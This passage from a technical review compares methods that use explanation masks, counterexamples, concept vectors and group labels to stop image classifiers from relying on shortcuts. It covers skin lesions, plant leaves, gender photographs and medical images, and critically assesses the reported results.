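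RRR may have performed poorly partly because of tuning. The researchers searched penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 10, while most of the successful 2017 experiments used 1,000. However, they chose settings on validation images with the same reversed shortcut as the test set, which should have helped every method.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch in question answering. VisFIS produced the most accurate model on CLEVR-XAI, but its explanations agreed less with the human annotations than the plain model's did (rank correlation of 0.23 versus 0.29). Across all their UpDn models, this agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy.

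An analysis of four million predictions suggests that an explanation's agreement with people matters only when the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness was measured by checking whether the model kept its confidence when only the highest-scoring regions remained, and lost it when those regions were removed. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement made essentially no difference. These are correlations, so they do not prove that better agreement caused the better answers.

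Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of "right reasons" help predict a model's accuracy on the shifted test set. Ordinary test accuracy alone correlated with shifted accuracy at 0.86, and adding measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance did not improve the correlation. Their shift changed how common each question type was. Ordinary accuracy would predict shifted accuracy much less well if a shortcut predicted nearly every label.

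### A zero gradient on a shortcut still in use

There is also a mathematical reason why a corrected explanation can leave the model uncorrected. An input gradient describes the model only very close to one input. Suppose a copyright tag is either absent ($s=0$) or present ($s=1$), and the network processes it with the function

$$g(s)=3s^2-2s^3,\qquad g'(s)=6s(1-s)$$

| Tag strength $s$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
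|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $g(s)$ | 0 | 0.028 | 0.5 | 0.972 | 1 |
| Slope $g'(s)$ | 0 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0 |

$g(s)$ rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at both ends, and every training image lies at one end or the other. If the network's score for "horse" over "dog" is $10g(s)-5$, adding the tag raises the probability of "horse" from 0.7% to 99.3%. Yet the RRR penalty on the tag is zero for every image, and so is the RBR penalty, because it contains the same gradient.

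RRR's use of summed log probabilities does not help here, because the score itself is flat.

Comparing the outputs with and without the tag reveals the shortcut, because $g(1)-g(0)=1$. Training with counterexamples includes this comparison. Integrated gradients from $s=0$ to $s=1$ would also detect the tag, since the average slope along that path is 1.

A shortcut with many values is harder to hide in this way. The grey square in Decoy MNIST has ten shades, so the network's output would have to be flat at each shade and change only between them. This may partly explain why RRR works so well on that dataset.

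### Changing explanations without changing predictions

The same freedom lets someone deliberately alter a model's explanations. Anders and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has very different explanation maps. They also demonstrated this in experiments with several explainers.

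A small example shows how this can work. Suppose the relevant feature $x_1$ and the shortcut $x_2$ are equal in all the data, and a model outputs $x_2$. Now replace it with

$$h(x)=x_2+(x_1-x_2)\,e^{-(x_1-x_2)^2/0.01}$$

Where the two features are equal, the second part is zero and the output is still $x_2$. But the gradient there is now 1 for the relevant feature and 0 for the shortcut, so the explanation looks perfect. When the features differ, say $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the exponential is nearly zero and the model outputs 1, following the shortcut as before.

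An unconfounded test set can distinguish $h$ from a model that simply outputs $x_1$, but a right-reasons loss computed on the training data cannot. The examples show that the loss would not prevent a model like $h$ or $g$, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

### Training on perturbed irrelevant features

Heo and colleagues showed that training can produce something similar. They trained a small network on points in a plane and used RRR to make it ignore the vertical coordinate. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty required. But it curved between those points, so predictions still depended on the vertical coordinate. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

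They also give a theoretical argument using Gaussian process regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data. Under their theorem, if the slope along the shortcut is exactly zero at every training point, moving the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to $\delta$. This minimum shrinks only as the fitted functions become smoother. The argument is weaker evidence than the experiment because the proof uses approximations and the constants in the bound depend on the labels and can be zero. It therefore does not show that every such model keeps the shortcut.

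To avoid the cost of smoothing the whole model, Heo and colleagues train directly on altered inputs:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The mask $m_n$ limits the change $\epsilon$ to the irrelevant features, and no feature may change by more than $\kappa$. Training lowers the loss for the most harmful change within these limits.

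Finding the most harmful change exactly is usually too hard. One approximation searches for it by following the gradient of the loss, which takes extra computation. Another, interval bound propagation, tracks the full range of possible values through each layer of the network and trains on the worst case. This gives a guaranteed bound but works poorly for large networks. Averaging over random noise is simpler.

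In the zero-slope example, setting $\kappa$ to 0.1 would allow only changes that alter $g$ by up to 0.028, so training would barely penalize the shortcut. If $\kappa$ exceeds 0.5, altered images with and without the tag can have the same value of $s$, so the tag no longer separates the classes reliably.

Heo and colleagues also tested their methods on photographs of plant leaves and skin lesions. The table gives percentage accuracy for the worse of the two leaf classes and for the worst skin lesion group. A coloured patch appears in about half of the photographs of harmless lesions.

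| Training | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| CDEP | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| RRR | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Worst-case changes and RRR | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and RRR | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Training on worst-case changes to the irrelevant features beat RRR by ten points on the leaves and four on the lesions. The leaf test probably favoured the first method, because the researchers changed irrelevant features there too by replacing each background with a uniform colour, while the lesion test used unaltered images.

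They found signs of RRR's smoothing cost on a small subset of Salient ImageNet, a collection with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. RRR lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Training with worst-case changes lowered it only to 93.8% and reduced reliance on irrelevant regions more.

### When explanations reduce the number of labels needed

Masks might also help by letting a model learn from fewer labelled examples. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out when this should happen. They treat an explanation as a constraint that rules out some models, so it takes fewer labels to find a good one among the rest.

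Suppose there are $n$ labelled examples and $k$ examples with explanations. Let $h$ be the model with the lowest training error among those that satisfy the constraints to within a tolerance $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on new data satisfies

$$\text{err}(h)\;\le\;\text{err}\big(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}\big)+2R_n\big(\mathcal H_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}\big)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

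The first term is the error of the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint. In the second term, $\mathcal H_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}$ is the set of models that satisfy a slightly looser constraint, and $R_n$ is its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels. The margin $\varepsilon_k$ is needed because a model may satisfy the constraints on the $k$ examples but not on others. It shrinks as $k$ grows, provided the set of possible models is not too rich.

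A good constraint lowers the second term without raising the first. If it rules out all the accurate models, the first term rises and the explanations do harm. The explanations need not be perfect, as long as the reduction in complexity outweighs the loss of accuracy.

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much the bound on complexity shrinks when the direction of the correct gradient is known to within an angle $\tau$. If inputs with 784 features are spread evenly over a sphere and the angle is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the bound is about 10% of its usual value under their formula. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, $n$, about 1% as many labels would be enough to reach the usual value.

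A mask provides far less information than that. The mask in Decoy MNIST rules out 16 of 784 pixels. For a linear model, the same kind of calculation gives a bound $\sqrt{768/784}\approx0.99$ times the original. That would save about 2% of the labels, which cannot explain the large gains from masks on this dataset.

The theory also assumes that new data resemble the training data, including the shortcut. Under that assumption, using the shortcut lowers the error, and forbidding it can only raise the first term. The zero-slope function $g$ would also satisfy the explanation constraint, since its gradient is zero on every image the data could contain. The bound therefore shows when explanations reduce the number of labels needed, but not whether they protect a model once the shortcut disappears.

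Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the model to satisfy the constraints while keeping its predictions on unlabelled data similar. The second retrains the model on the labels and the adjusted model's predictions. On artificial regression tasks, explanations in the form of exact gradients for 20 examples helped most when labels were scarce, which matches the theory.

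They also classified YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, taking approximate gradients from simple keyword rules such as "delicious means positive". Even with these imperfect explanations, their algorithm beat both training on labels alone and training with a penalty similar to RRR for most training-set sizes.

### Learning from a few explained examples

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, also target small datasets but avoid input gradients. They argue that heat maps are unreliable, and that the label loss and the right-reasons loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions when training minimises their sum. Their method alternates between the two goals.

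1. **Learn the labels.** The whole network takes an ordinary training step.
2. **Match the important features.** The network processes the full image and a copy in which everything outside the mask is blank. An extra layer, placed between the convolutional layers and the classifier, learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the masked copy. Only this layer changes.

The masks mark a small region that is enough to determine the label. In the main artificial dataset, foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones, and the mask covers part of the head. The researchers also used photographs of two similar bird species, with masks on the beaks.

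In the shortcut test, each training image had an added square whose position or colour revealed the class. The test images had no squares. A further test set contained only the heads of the foxes and cats, to check whether the models had learned to tell triangles from circles. The table gives average accuracy as a fraction and includes an RRR-style gradient penalty for comparison.

| Training images | Test | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-stage method |
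|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no squares | Fox or cat | 0.621 | 0.601 | 0.799 |
| 100, with squares | Fox or cat | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.727 |
| 100, with squares | Triangle or circle | 0.601 | 0.613 | 0.751 |
| 1,000, no squares | Fox or cat | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.903 |
| 1,000, with squares | Fox or cat | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.728 |
| 60, no squares | Bird species | 0.684 | 0.749 | 0.860 |
| 60, with squares | Bird species | 0.698 | 0.733 | 0.878 |

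The two-stage method performed best in every comparison in the table. Its advantage on triangles and circles is useful evidence that the models had learned the intended rule, because it does not depend on heat maps. Using ten times as many images greatly improved the plain model when there were no squares but hardly helped when there were, so more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut.

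Without squares, the masks could also save money. At the prices Tao and Shokri quote, a label costs 1.2 cents and a mask 3.6 cents, so labelling and masking 100 images costs $4.80. Reaching the same accuracy with labels alone would take 500 to 1,000 images, which would cost $6 to $12 to label, plus the cost of obtaining the images.

The comparison with the gradient penalty is uneven because, on the fox and cat images, Tao and Shokri tried several learning rates for their own method but describe only one for the others. That rate was ten times the one their method used without squares, which might explain why accuracy varied so much from run to run with the plain model and the gradient penalty.

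Alternating between the two losses may not be the main reason for the gain either. With 100 fox and cat images and no squares, training on both losses together reached 0.788, almost the same as the 0.799 from alternating, although alternating was much better on the birds. No run used misplaced masks, the control that HINT failed, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on marking the right region.

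## Tests on shortcuts that occur naturally

In the decoy experiments, the researchers knew where the shortcut was and could randomise it in the test images. A natural dataset may contain several shortcuts, including some that nobody has noticed. Its test images also usually come from the same source as the training images, so they contain the same shortcuts.

This makes a successful correction hard to recognise. Schramowski and colleagues used RRR to penalise the copyright tags in five classes from PASCAL VOC, where only horse pictures had them. The heat maps moved off the tags, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The model may have lost a useful cue, since the test pictures had tags too, but the penalty probably also reduced accuracy in some other way. If the classes were equal in size and a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues found, only 4% of the test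 images would have one, which is unlikely to explain the whole five-point drop.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The most studied natural shortcut is in photographs of skin lesions published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Rieger and colleagues used 19,372 photographs of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, but none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore learn to classify any lesion with a patch as benign.

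A program generated the masks, so nobody had to draw them. It split each photograph into segments of similar colour and marked those that differed strongly from light skin. On darker skin, this rule could mark the skin itself. CDEP then pushed the importance of the marked segments towards zero. The network was a pretrained VGG-16 in which only the last, fully connected layers were trained.

The table gives averages over three runs, on all test images and on those without patches.

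| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure. But the model trained without patched images could not have learned the shortcut, and its AUC on patch-free images was only 0.01 higher than the plain model's. Removing the shortcut therefore brought little benefit on this test. CDEP also improved results on the full test set, where patches still help to identify benign lesions. Rieger and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises better. The penalty may also have helped in a way unrelated to the patches, since on Decoy MNIST, CDEP gained almost as much from meaningless masks as from correct ones.

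RRR's poor result was probably due more to the settings than to the method. Memory limits forced the researchers to use batches of 16 images and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better values. In the later six-method benchmark, which also used VGG-16 on ISIC photographs, RRR barely reduced accuracy.

### What a patch-free test set can measure

Leaving out patched images makes the test harder, but it does not expose a model that relies on patches. Suppose the network's score for "benign" is

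$$s(x)=\ell(x)+b\,p(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the evidence from the lesion, $p(x)$ is 1 if there is a patch and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the weight on the patch. On patch-free images the second term is zero, so the score is the same whether $b$ is 0 or 100. A model that would dismiss any cancer with a plaster beside it can get the same AUC as one that ignores plasters.

The test can reveal only indirect damage, such as a network learning less about lesions because patches made the task easy. Decoy MNIST is much stricter because every test image still has a square, whose shade is now misleading. The equivalent for skin lesions would be to paste patches onto photographs of cancers and count how many predictions switch to "benign".

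### Six methods on the same shortcut

Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark included ISIC 2019, with about 21,000 photographs and five runs per method. On the main test set, which excluded patched images, no method beat the plain model's 88.4%, and RBR scored only 80.3%. RBR also reached only 92.6% on the training images, while every other method reached 100%.

They built a second test set in which all the benign photographs had patches. The malignant photographs were the same in both sets. The table gives accuracy on each set and the wrong-reason scores (the share of the patch that an explainer highlights), all in percent.

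| Method | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, benign with patches | Gap | WR, input gradient | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 4.6 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 94.2 ± 0.3 | 6.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 80.3 ± 5.6 | 94.5 ± 1.4 | 14.2 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
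| CDEP | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 4.4 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 5.1 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 92.6 ± 0.2 | 5.1 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

Most of the wrong-reason scores fell. The two exceptions were counterexamples, which raised the score slightly on Grad-CAM maps, and CDEP, which raised it on LIME maps. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless state that the score fell for every method. They conclude that the methods can improve a model's explanations even when accuracy stays the same, and they regard this as proof that the methods are useful.

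The flat accuracy on patch-free images is weak evidence that the corrections failed, because that test could hardly have shown an improvement. The accuracy gap between patched and patch-free images is more informative. Friedrich and colleagues take the higher accuracy on patched images as a sign that the models still use the patches to some extent. By that standard, RRR and RBR increased the models' reliance on patches. With RRR, the gap grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points, even though the wrong-reason score on input gradients halved.

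RBR has the largest gap between the two sets, at 14.2 points. Because both sets contain the same malignant photographs, its extra errors on the patch-free set must come from benign lesions without patches. A model that relied heavily on patches would make these errors. Only RRR with Grad-CAM and CDEP narrowed the gap, by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance on patches, since benign lesions with patches may be easier to recognise for other reasons.

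Average accuracy can also hide errors on malignant lesions, because benign lesions are so common. If the benchmark's data had the same proportions as those of Rieger and colleagues, a model that called every lesion benign would score about 81% on the patch-free test. Heo and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the group of skin lesions where each model did worst, and both RRR and CDEP scored four to five points higher than the plain model.

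### A second shortcut in the same photographs

Once RRR had penalised the patches, the dark corners stood out in the heat maps. Friedrich and colleagues count this discovery as a benefit of the interactive loop, because a person can then mark the second shortcut too. So far, only heat maps suggest that the corners affect predictions. Confirming it would require brightening or cropping the corners and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

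The corners were present in the training images and both test sets, so if they are a shortcut, they may have inflated all the accuracy figures. Because of this discovery, Friedrich and colleagues ran their remaining tests only on the decoy datasets, so their benchmark has no results on natural shortcuts for misplaced masks, incomplete masks or small numbers of masks.

### Nutrient solution behind sugar-beet leaves

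Schramowski and colleagues found a natural shortcut while trying to detect *Cercospora* leaf spot in sugar beet. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel), and photographed them on five consecutive days. They kept all the photographs of a disc in either the training set or the validation set. The dataset has 504 healthy samples and 1,906 infected ones, of which only about half had visible spots.

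Each sample had a colour image and a hyperspectral image, which records many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. Balanced accuracy was 89% on the colour images and 99% on the hyperspectral images. Because 99% seemed too high for such a difficult task, the researchers looked at Grad-CAM maps. On infected samples, the hyperspectral network focused on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots.

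Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. This difference was therefore a reliable sign of disease in the laboratory, but it would be useless in a field.

The researchers then retrained the networks with the Grad-CAM version of RRR, masking the background in every image. The hyperspectral network's maps moved onto the leaf, covering nearly all the tissue on healthy samples and often highlighting individual spots on infected ones. These maps are weak evidence of success because the researchers had chosen $\lambda$ by inspecting such maps.

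For stronger evidence, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value for each band of light, using either the average of the background or the average of the whole image. The table gives the hyperspectral network's balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over five cross-validation runs.

| Test images | Labels only | RRR with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99 | 95 |
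| Average background value | 81 | 87 |
| Average value of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

The corrected network scored four points lower than the plain one on the original images but higher on both altered sets, by 6 points with one replacement background and 32 with the other. When the background was filled with the whole-image average, the plain network did no better than guessing. That fill looks less like agar, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar images rather than the loss of the shortcut. The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, so it may still have used the agar a little. Shao and colleagues later filled the background of such leaves with random values and found a smaller gain from plain RRR.

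The correction did not fully work on the colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable maps in every run. They suggest that the hyperspectral network had an alternative to the agar, because healthy and infected tissue differ in light outside the visible range. In the colour images, half of the infected leaves had no visible spots, and penalising the shortcut could not add the missing evidence.

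### Gender classification from photographs

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) examines a more diffuse shortcut. Gender classifiers often rely on stereotypical cues, such as the objects around a person. The researchers selected 1,830 MS COCO photographs, each with one person in the foreground, half labelled male and half female. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, and corrected it with CAIPI, RRR or a hybrid of the two, using the outlines of people in place of human feedback.

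A program made each counterexample by distorting the colours outside the person, for example by inverting them. Each round of correction used five photographs, either ones the model was unsure about or ones it classified correctly with over 90% confidence. CAIPI and the hybrid added one, three or five counterexamples for each photograph.

RRR and the hybrid used either Grad-CAM or bounded logit attention (BLA) as the explainer. BLA is a module inside the network that learns to select the feature maps used for the prediction. The table shows the plain model and some of the 22 corrected versions. The Dice scores measure how much the explanation overlaps with the person's outline.

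| Training | Dice | Attribution on background (%) | Accuracy (%) | Women's share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.316 | 74 | 74.6 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI, unsure, one copy | 0.343 | 70 | 75.4 | 52.8 |
| CAIPI, confident, five copies | 0.502 | 58 | 66.1 | 52.0 |
| RRR, Grad-CAM, confident | 0.328 | 67 | 71.1 | 52.6 |
| RRR, BLA, confident | 0.356 | 64 | 72.4 | 53.0 |
| Hybrid, Grad-CAM, confident, one copy | 0.487 | 51 | 73.3 | 52.9 |
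| Hybrid, BLA, confident, one copy | 0.463 | 54 | 74.9 | 53.2 |

CAIPI and the hybrid moved explanations onto the person much more than RRR did. The hybrid with one copy was the best compromise, with nearly as much overlap as the best CAIPI run and far less loss of accuracy. Correcting confident predictions usually worked better than correcting uncertain ones. The usual advice in active learning is the opposite, but this result makes sense for shortcuts because a model that relies on one is often confident.

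Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 corrected runs. The largest gain, from 74.58% to 75.42%, is about two photographs if the test set had the stated 257, but only one if it had 118. The test set may have had 118, because the accuracies of the plain model and all six CAIPI runs correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 118 but not out of 257. The reported training, validation and test sets also add up to 1,712 photographs, 118 fewer than the full dataset.

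Satriani and colleagues also report fairer models, because errors became more evenly split between men and women in most runs. But the split can become more even while accuracy falls for both groups. In their example, CAIPI with five copies, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0% while the total number of errors rose by a third. Misclassified women rose from 13.7% to 17.6% of the test photographs, and misclassified men from 11.7% to 16.3%.

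None of these results shows that the models stopped using stereotypes. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, so the same associations probably hold in both. The outlines also include clothing, so masking the background can't prevent a model from relying on it. A more direct test would use photographs that break the associations, or put the same person in front of different backgrounds.

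### Recent work on medical images

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that shortcuts are still common in medical models, including newer kinds. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested how a model that handles both images and text distinguished normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the main concepts the model used was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, both signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. An annotator could mark such wires as easily as a coloured patch.

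Other medical shortcuts are impossible to mark by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists visible ones, such as surgical pen marks and chest drains, but also cites evidence that models can predict a patient's race from medical images even when experts see no sign of it. Such a signal may be spread across the whole image, in which case annotators could not find a region to mark as wrong or separate it from the evidence of disease.

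*RoentMod* (2025) uses an approach close to counterexamples. It combines two existing image generators to edit real chest X-rays, and radiologists judged whether the edits were accurate. It targets a shortcut in models trained to detect several conditions, which may use signs of one condition to predict another because the two often occur together. Editing one condition into an X-ray shows whether the prediction for the other changes. A mask would not catch this shortcut, because both conditions are real findings and marking either region as irrelevant in general would be misleading.

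In vision transformers, the problem may also arise inside the network. *Beyond Classification* (2026) describes "spatial collapse", in which a transformer compresses local signs of disease into one summary of the image and loses the link to their locations. The prediction can be correct even when the summary is only weakly tied to the lesion. The study investigates whether more structured pre-training can prevent this.

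### Which findings from planted shortcuts carry over

The effects on heat maps were similar for natural and artificial shortcuts. On the skin lesion images, RRR with Grad-CAM almost cleared the marked region from Grad-CAM maps, but LIME maps still highlighted it. The same happened on Decoy MNIST. RBR was also unstable on both kinds of shortcut.

The large gains in accuracy carried over only to the leaf images, where the researchers had altered the shortcut in the test set. On the skin lesion images and gender photographs, models could rely on the shortcut without losing test accuracy, so the lack of large gains does not show that the methods fail on natural data.

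RRR ranked first in the benchmark but has not done as well on natural shortcuts. It did worse than CDEP in the 2020 skin-lesion test, although poor settings may explain that, and it changed the gender classifier's explanations less than CAIPI did. On the decoys, RRR needed far fewer annotations than counterexamples did. The reversal may be due to the kind of shortcut, since a grey square looks much the same everywhere, whereas the background of a photograph varies, and distorting it gives the model new examples of what to ignore.

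None of these tests on skin lesions, leaves or gender photographs included a control with deliberately misplaced masks. That control is most needed for CDEP's gain on skin lesions.

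## Comparisons with methods that use other kinds of supervision

Some shortcuts in medical images have no region that an annotator could mark, but a person may still be able to name such a shortcut, sort images by it, or notice when it has fooled a model. Several correction methods use this knowledge instead of pixel masks. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five of these methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

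### Group labels and worst-group accuracy

A group label records an image's class and the value of the shortcut feature. The Waterbirds photographs, for example, form four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The groups in which the bird and background don't match are usually rare, and are called minority groups. The annotator only has to note "land" or "water" for each image.

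Group labels also allow a stricter measure of success. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(f)=\min_{g}\;\Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid x\text{ belongs to group }g\big)$$

Suppose a model is 99% and 97% accurate on two matched groups that make up 98% of the data, and 60% and 40% accurate on two equally rare mismatched groups. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Average group accuracy, which counts every group equally, is 74%.

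Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to do well on its worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{n\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with high losses. A large network can memorise a few minority images and still use the shortcut on new ones, so Group DRO also needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

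Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a trained model, using equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the relevant features and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

### From pixels to concepts

A network can also represent a shortcut as a direction among the activations of one of its layers, known as a concept activation vector. To find it, an annotator sorts some images into those with the shortcut and those without. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), compute the vector as

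$$h=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t(x)-\bar t\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, $t(x)$ is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 otherwise, and bars mark averages. The result points from the average activations without the shortcut to the average with it. In tests where the researchers inserted the shortcut themselves, this vector matched the true average change in activations with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Vectors from the usual method, which trains a linear model to separate the two sets, scored below 0.6.

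Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) sets every image's activations along this direction, $h$, to the average for shortcut-free images, which leaves no variation along $h$ for later layers to use. Because the change applies to every class, it can also remove information that some classes need.

Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) keeps the activations and penalises the model's sensitivity to them along $h$:

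$$L_{\text{RR}}(x)=\Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot\tilde f(a(x))\big]\cdot h\Big)^2$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and $m$ sets which classes the penalty applies to. Training adds this term to the prediction loss with weight $\lambda$, as in RRR. It also freezes the layers up to the chosen one, because $h$ would stop representing the shortcut if they changed.

For one image, the RRR penalty can be written in the same form:

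$$\sum_{d\,\text{marked}}\big(\nabla_x s\cdot e_d\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the summed log probabilities and $e_d$ is the direction that changes only pixel $d$. RR-ClArC therefore replaces the marked pixels with a single direction in a later layer. Suppose $h=(0.6,0.8)$ and the gradient is $(1,2)$. The penalty is $(0.6+1.6)^2=4.84$. If training changes the gradient to $(1,-0.75)$, the penalty is zero, although both activations still affect the prediction. A direction can thus separate a colour from a shape that occupies the same pixels, provided that the layer represents them differently. Like RRR, however, RR-ClArC only checks the gradient at the training examples.

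### RR-ClArC compared with RRR

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two penalties on four shortcuts. They created three by brightening hand X-rays, altering the lowest bit of pixel values in skin-lesion images, and adding a timestamp to ImageNet photographs. The fourth occurs naturally in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which people with visible collars are less often blond.

The table gives percentage accuracy on test images that contain the shortcut, averaged here over the three networks they used (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0).

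| Shortcut | Labels only | RRR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, hand X-rays | 46.8 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| Lowest bit, skin lesions | 51.5 | 57.5 | 46.2 | 67.9 |
| Timestamp, ImageNet | 49.9 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 |
| Collar, CelebA | 66.5 | 80.5 | 60.1 | 81.8 |

RR-ClArC beat RRR in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 25 points for brightness but only 1.3 for collars. On test images without the shortcut, its average accuracy was up to about two points lower than RRR's.

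Dreyer and colleagues conclude that RRR works well only for shortcuts confined to one part of the image, here the timestamp and the collar. Their results support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because RRR gained about six points on both the timestamp and the lowest-bit shortcut, which covers the whole image. The masks for the two whole-image shortcuts marked every pixel, so RRR shrank all input gradients. That could plausibly weaken a shortcut made of tiny pixel changes, but it would do little against a large change in brightness.

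The collar masks came from thresholded heat maps instead of hand-drawn outlines, so better masks might have closed RRR's small gap there. RR-ClArC also added less training time on VGG-16, about 20% compared with 73% for RRR, because it only computes gradients back to the chosen layer.

### Counterfactual images checked by a teacher

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher judges edited images. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* while working on a classifier of ovarian follicles in rat tissue. The correct cue is the number of cell layers around the follicle. Heat maps showed that the classifier was not using this cue, but they did not show what it used instead. When a generative model edited the images until the prediction changed, the follicles often grew or shrank,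 which suggested that the classifier relied on size.

CFKD turns this kind of check into a training procedure.

1. **Edit.** A generative model makes a realistic change to an image until the classifier predicts the other class.
2. **Judge.** The teacher decides whether the image now really belongs to the other class.
3. **Retrain.** If it does not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

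A small follicle that has grown but still has one layer of cells therefore becomes a training example of a large follicle with the same label. CAIPI's counterexamples work similarly, but a person must first mark the wrong component. In CFKD, the editing process finds the shortcut, and the teacher only needs to recognise the class.

The teacher can be a person or an "oracle", a second model trained on data without the shortcut. Most experiments use an oracle because it can evaluate thousands of images. Bender and colleagues report that human feedback gave comparable results in one experiment.

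### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested CFKD, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR on five two-class datasets with very few minority examples.

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Smiling:** the shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark.
- **CelebA Blond:** the shortcut is gender.
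- **Camelyon17:** the task is to detect breast-cancer metastases in tissue images, and the shortcut is a colour difference between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the shortcut is follicle size.

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the version with two minority groups, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of each class's images. In the version with one, it matched in 98% of one class's images and half of the other's. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

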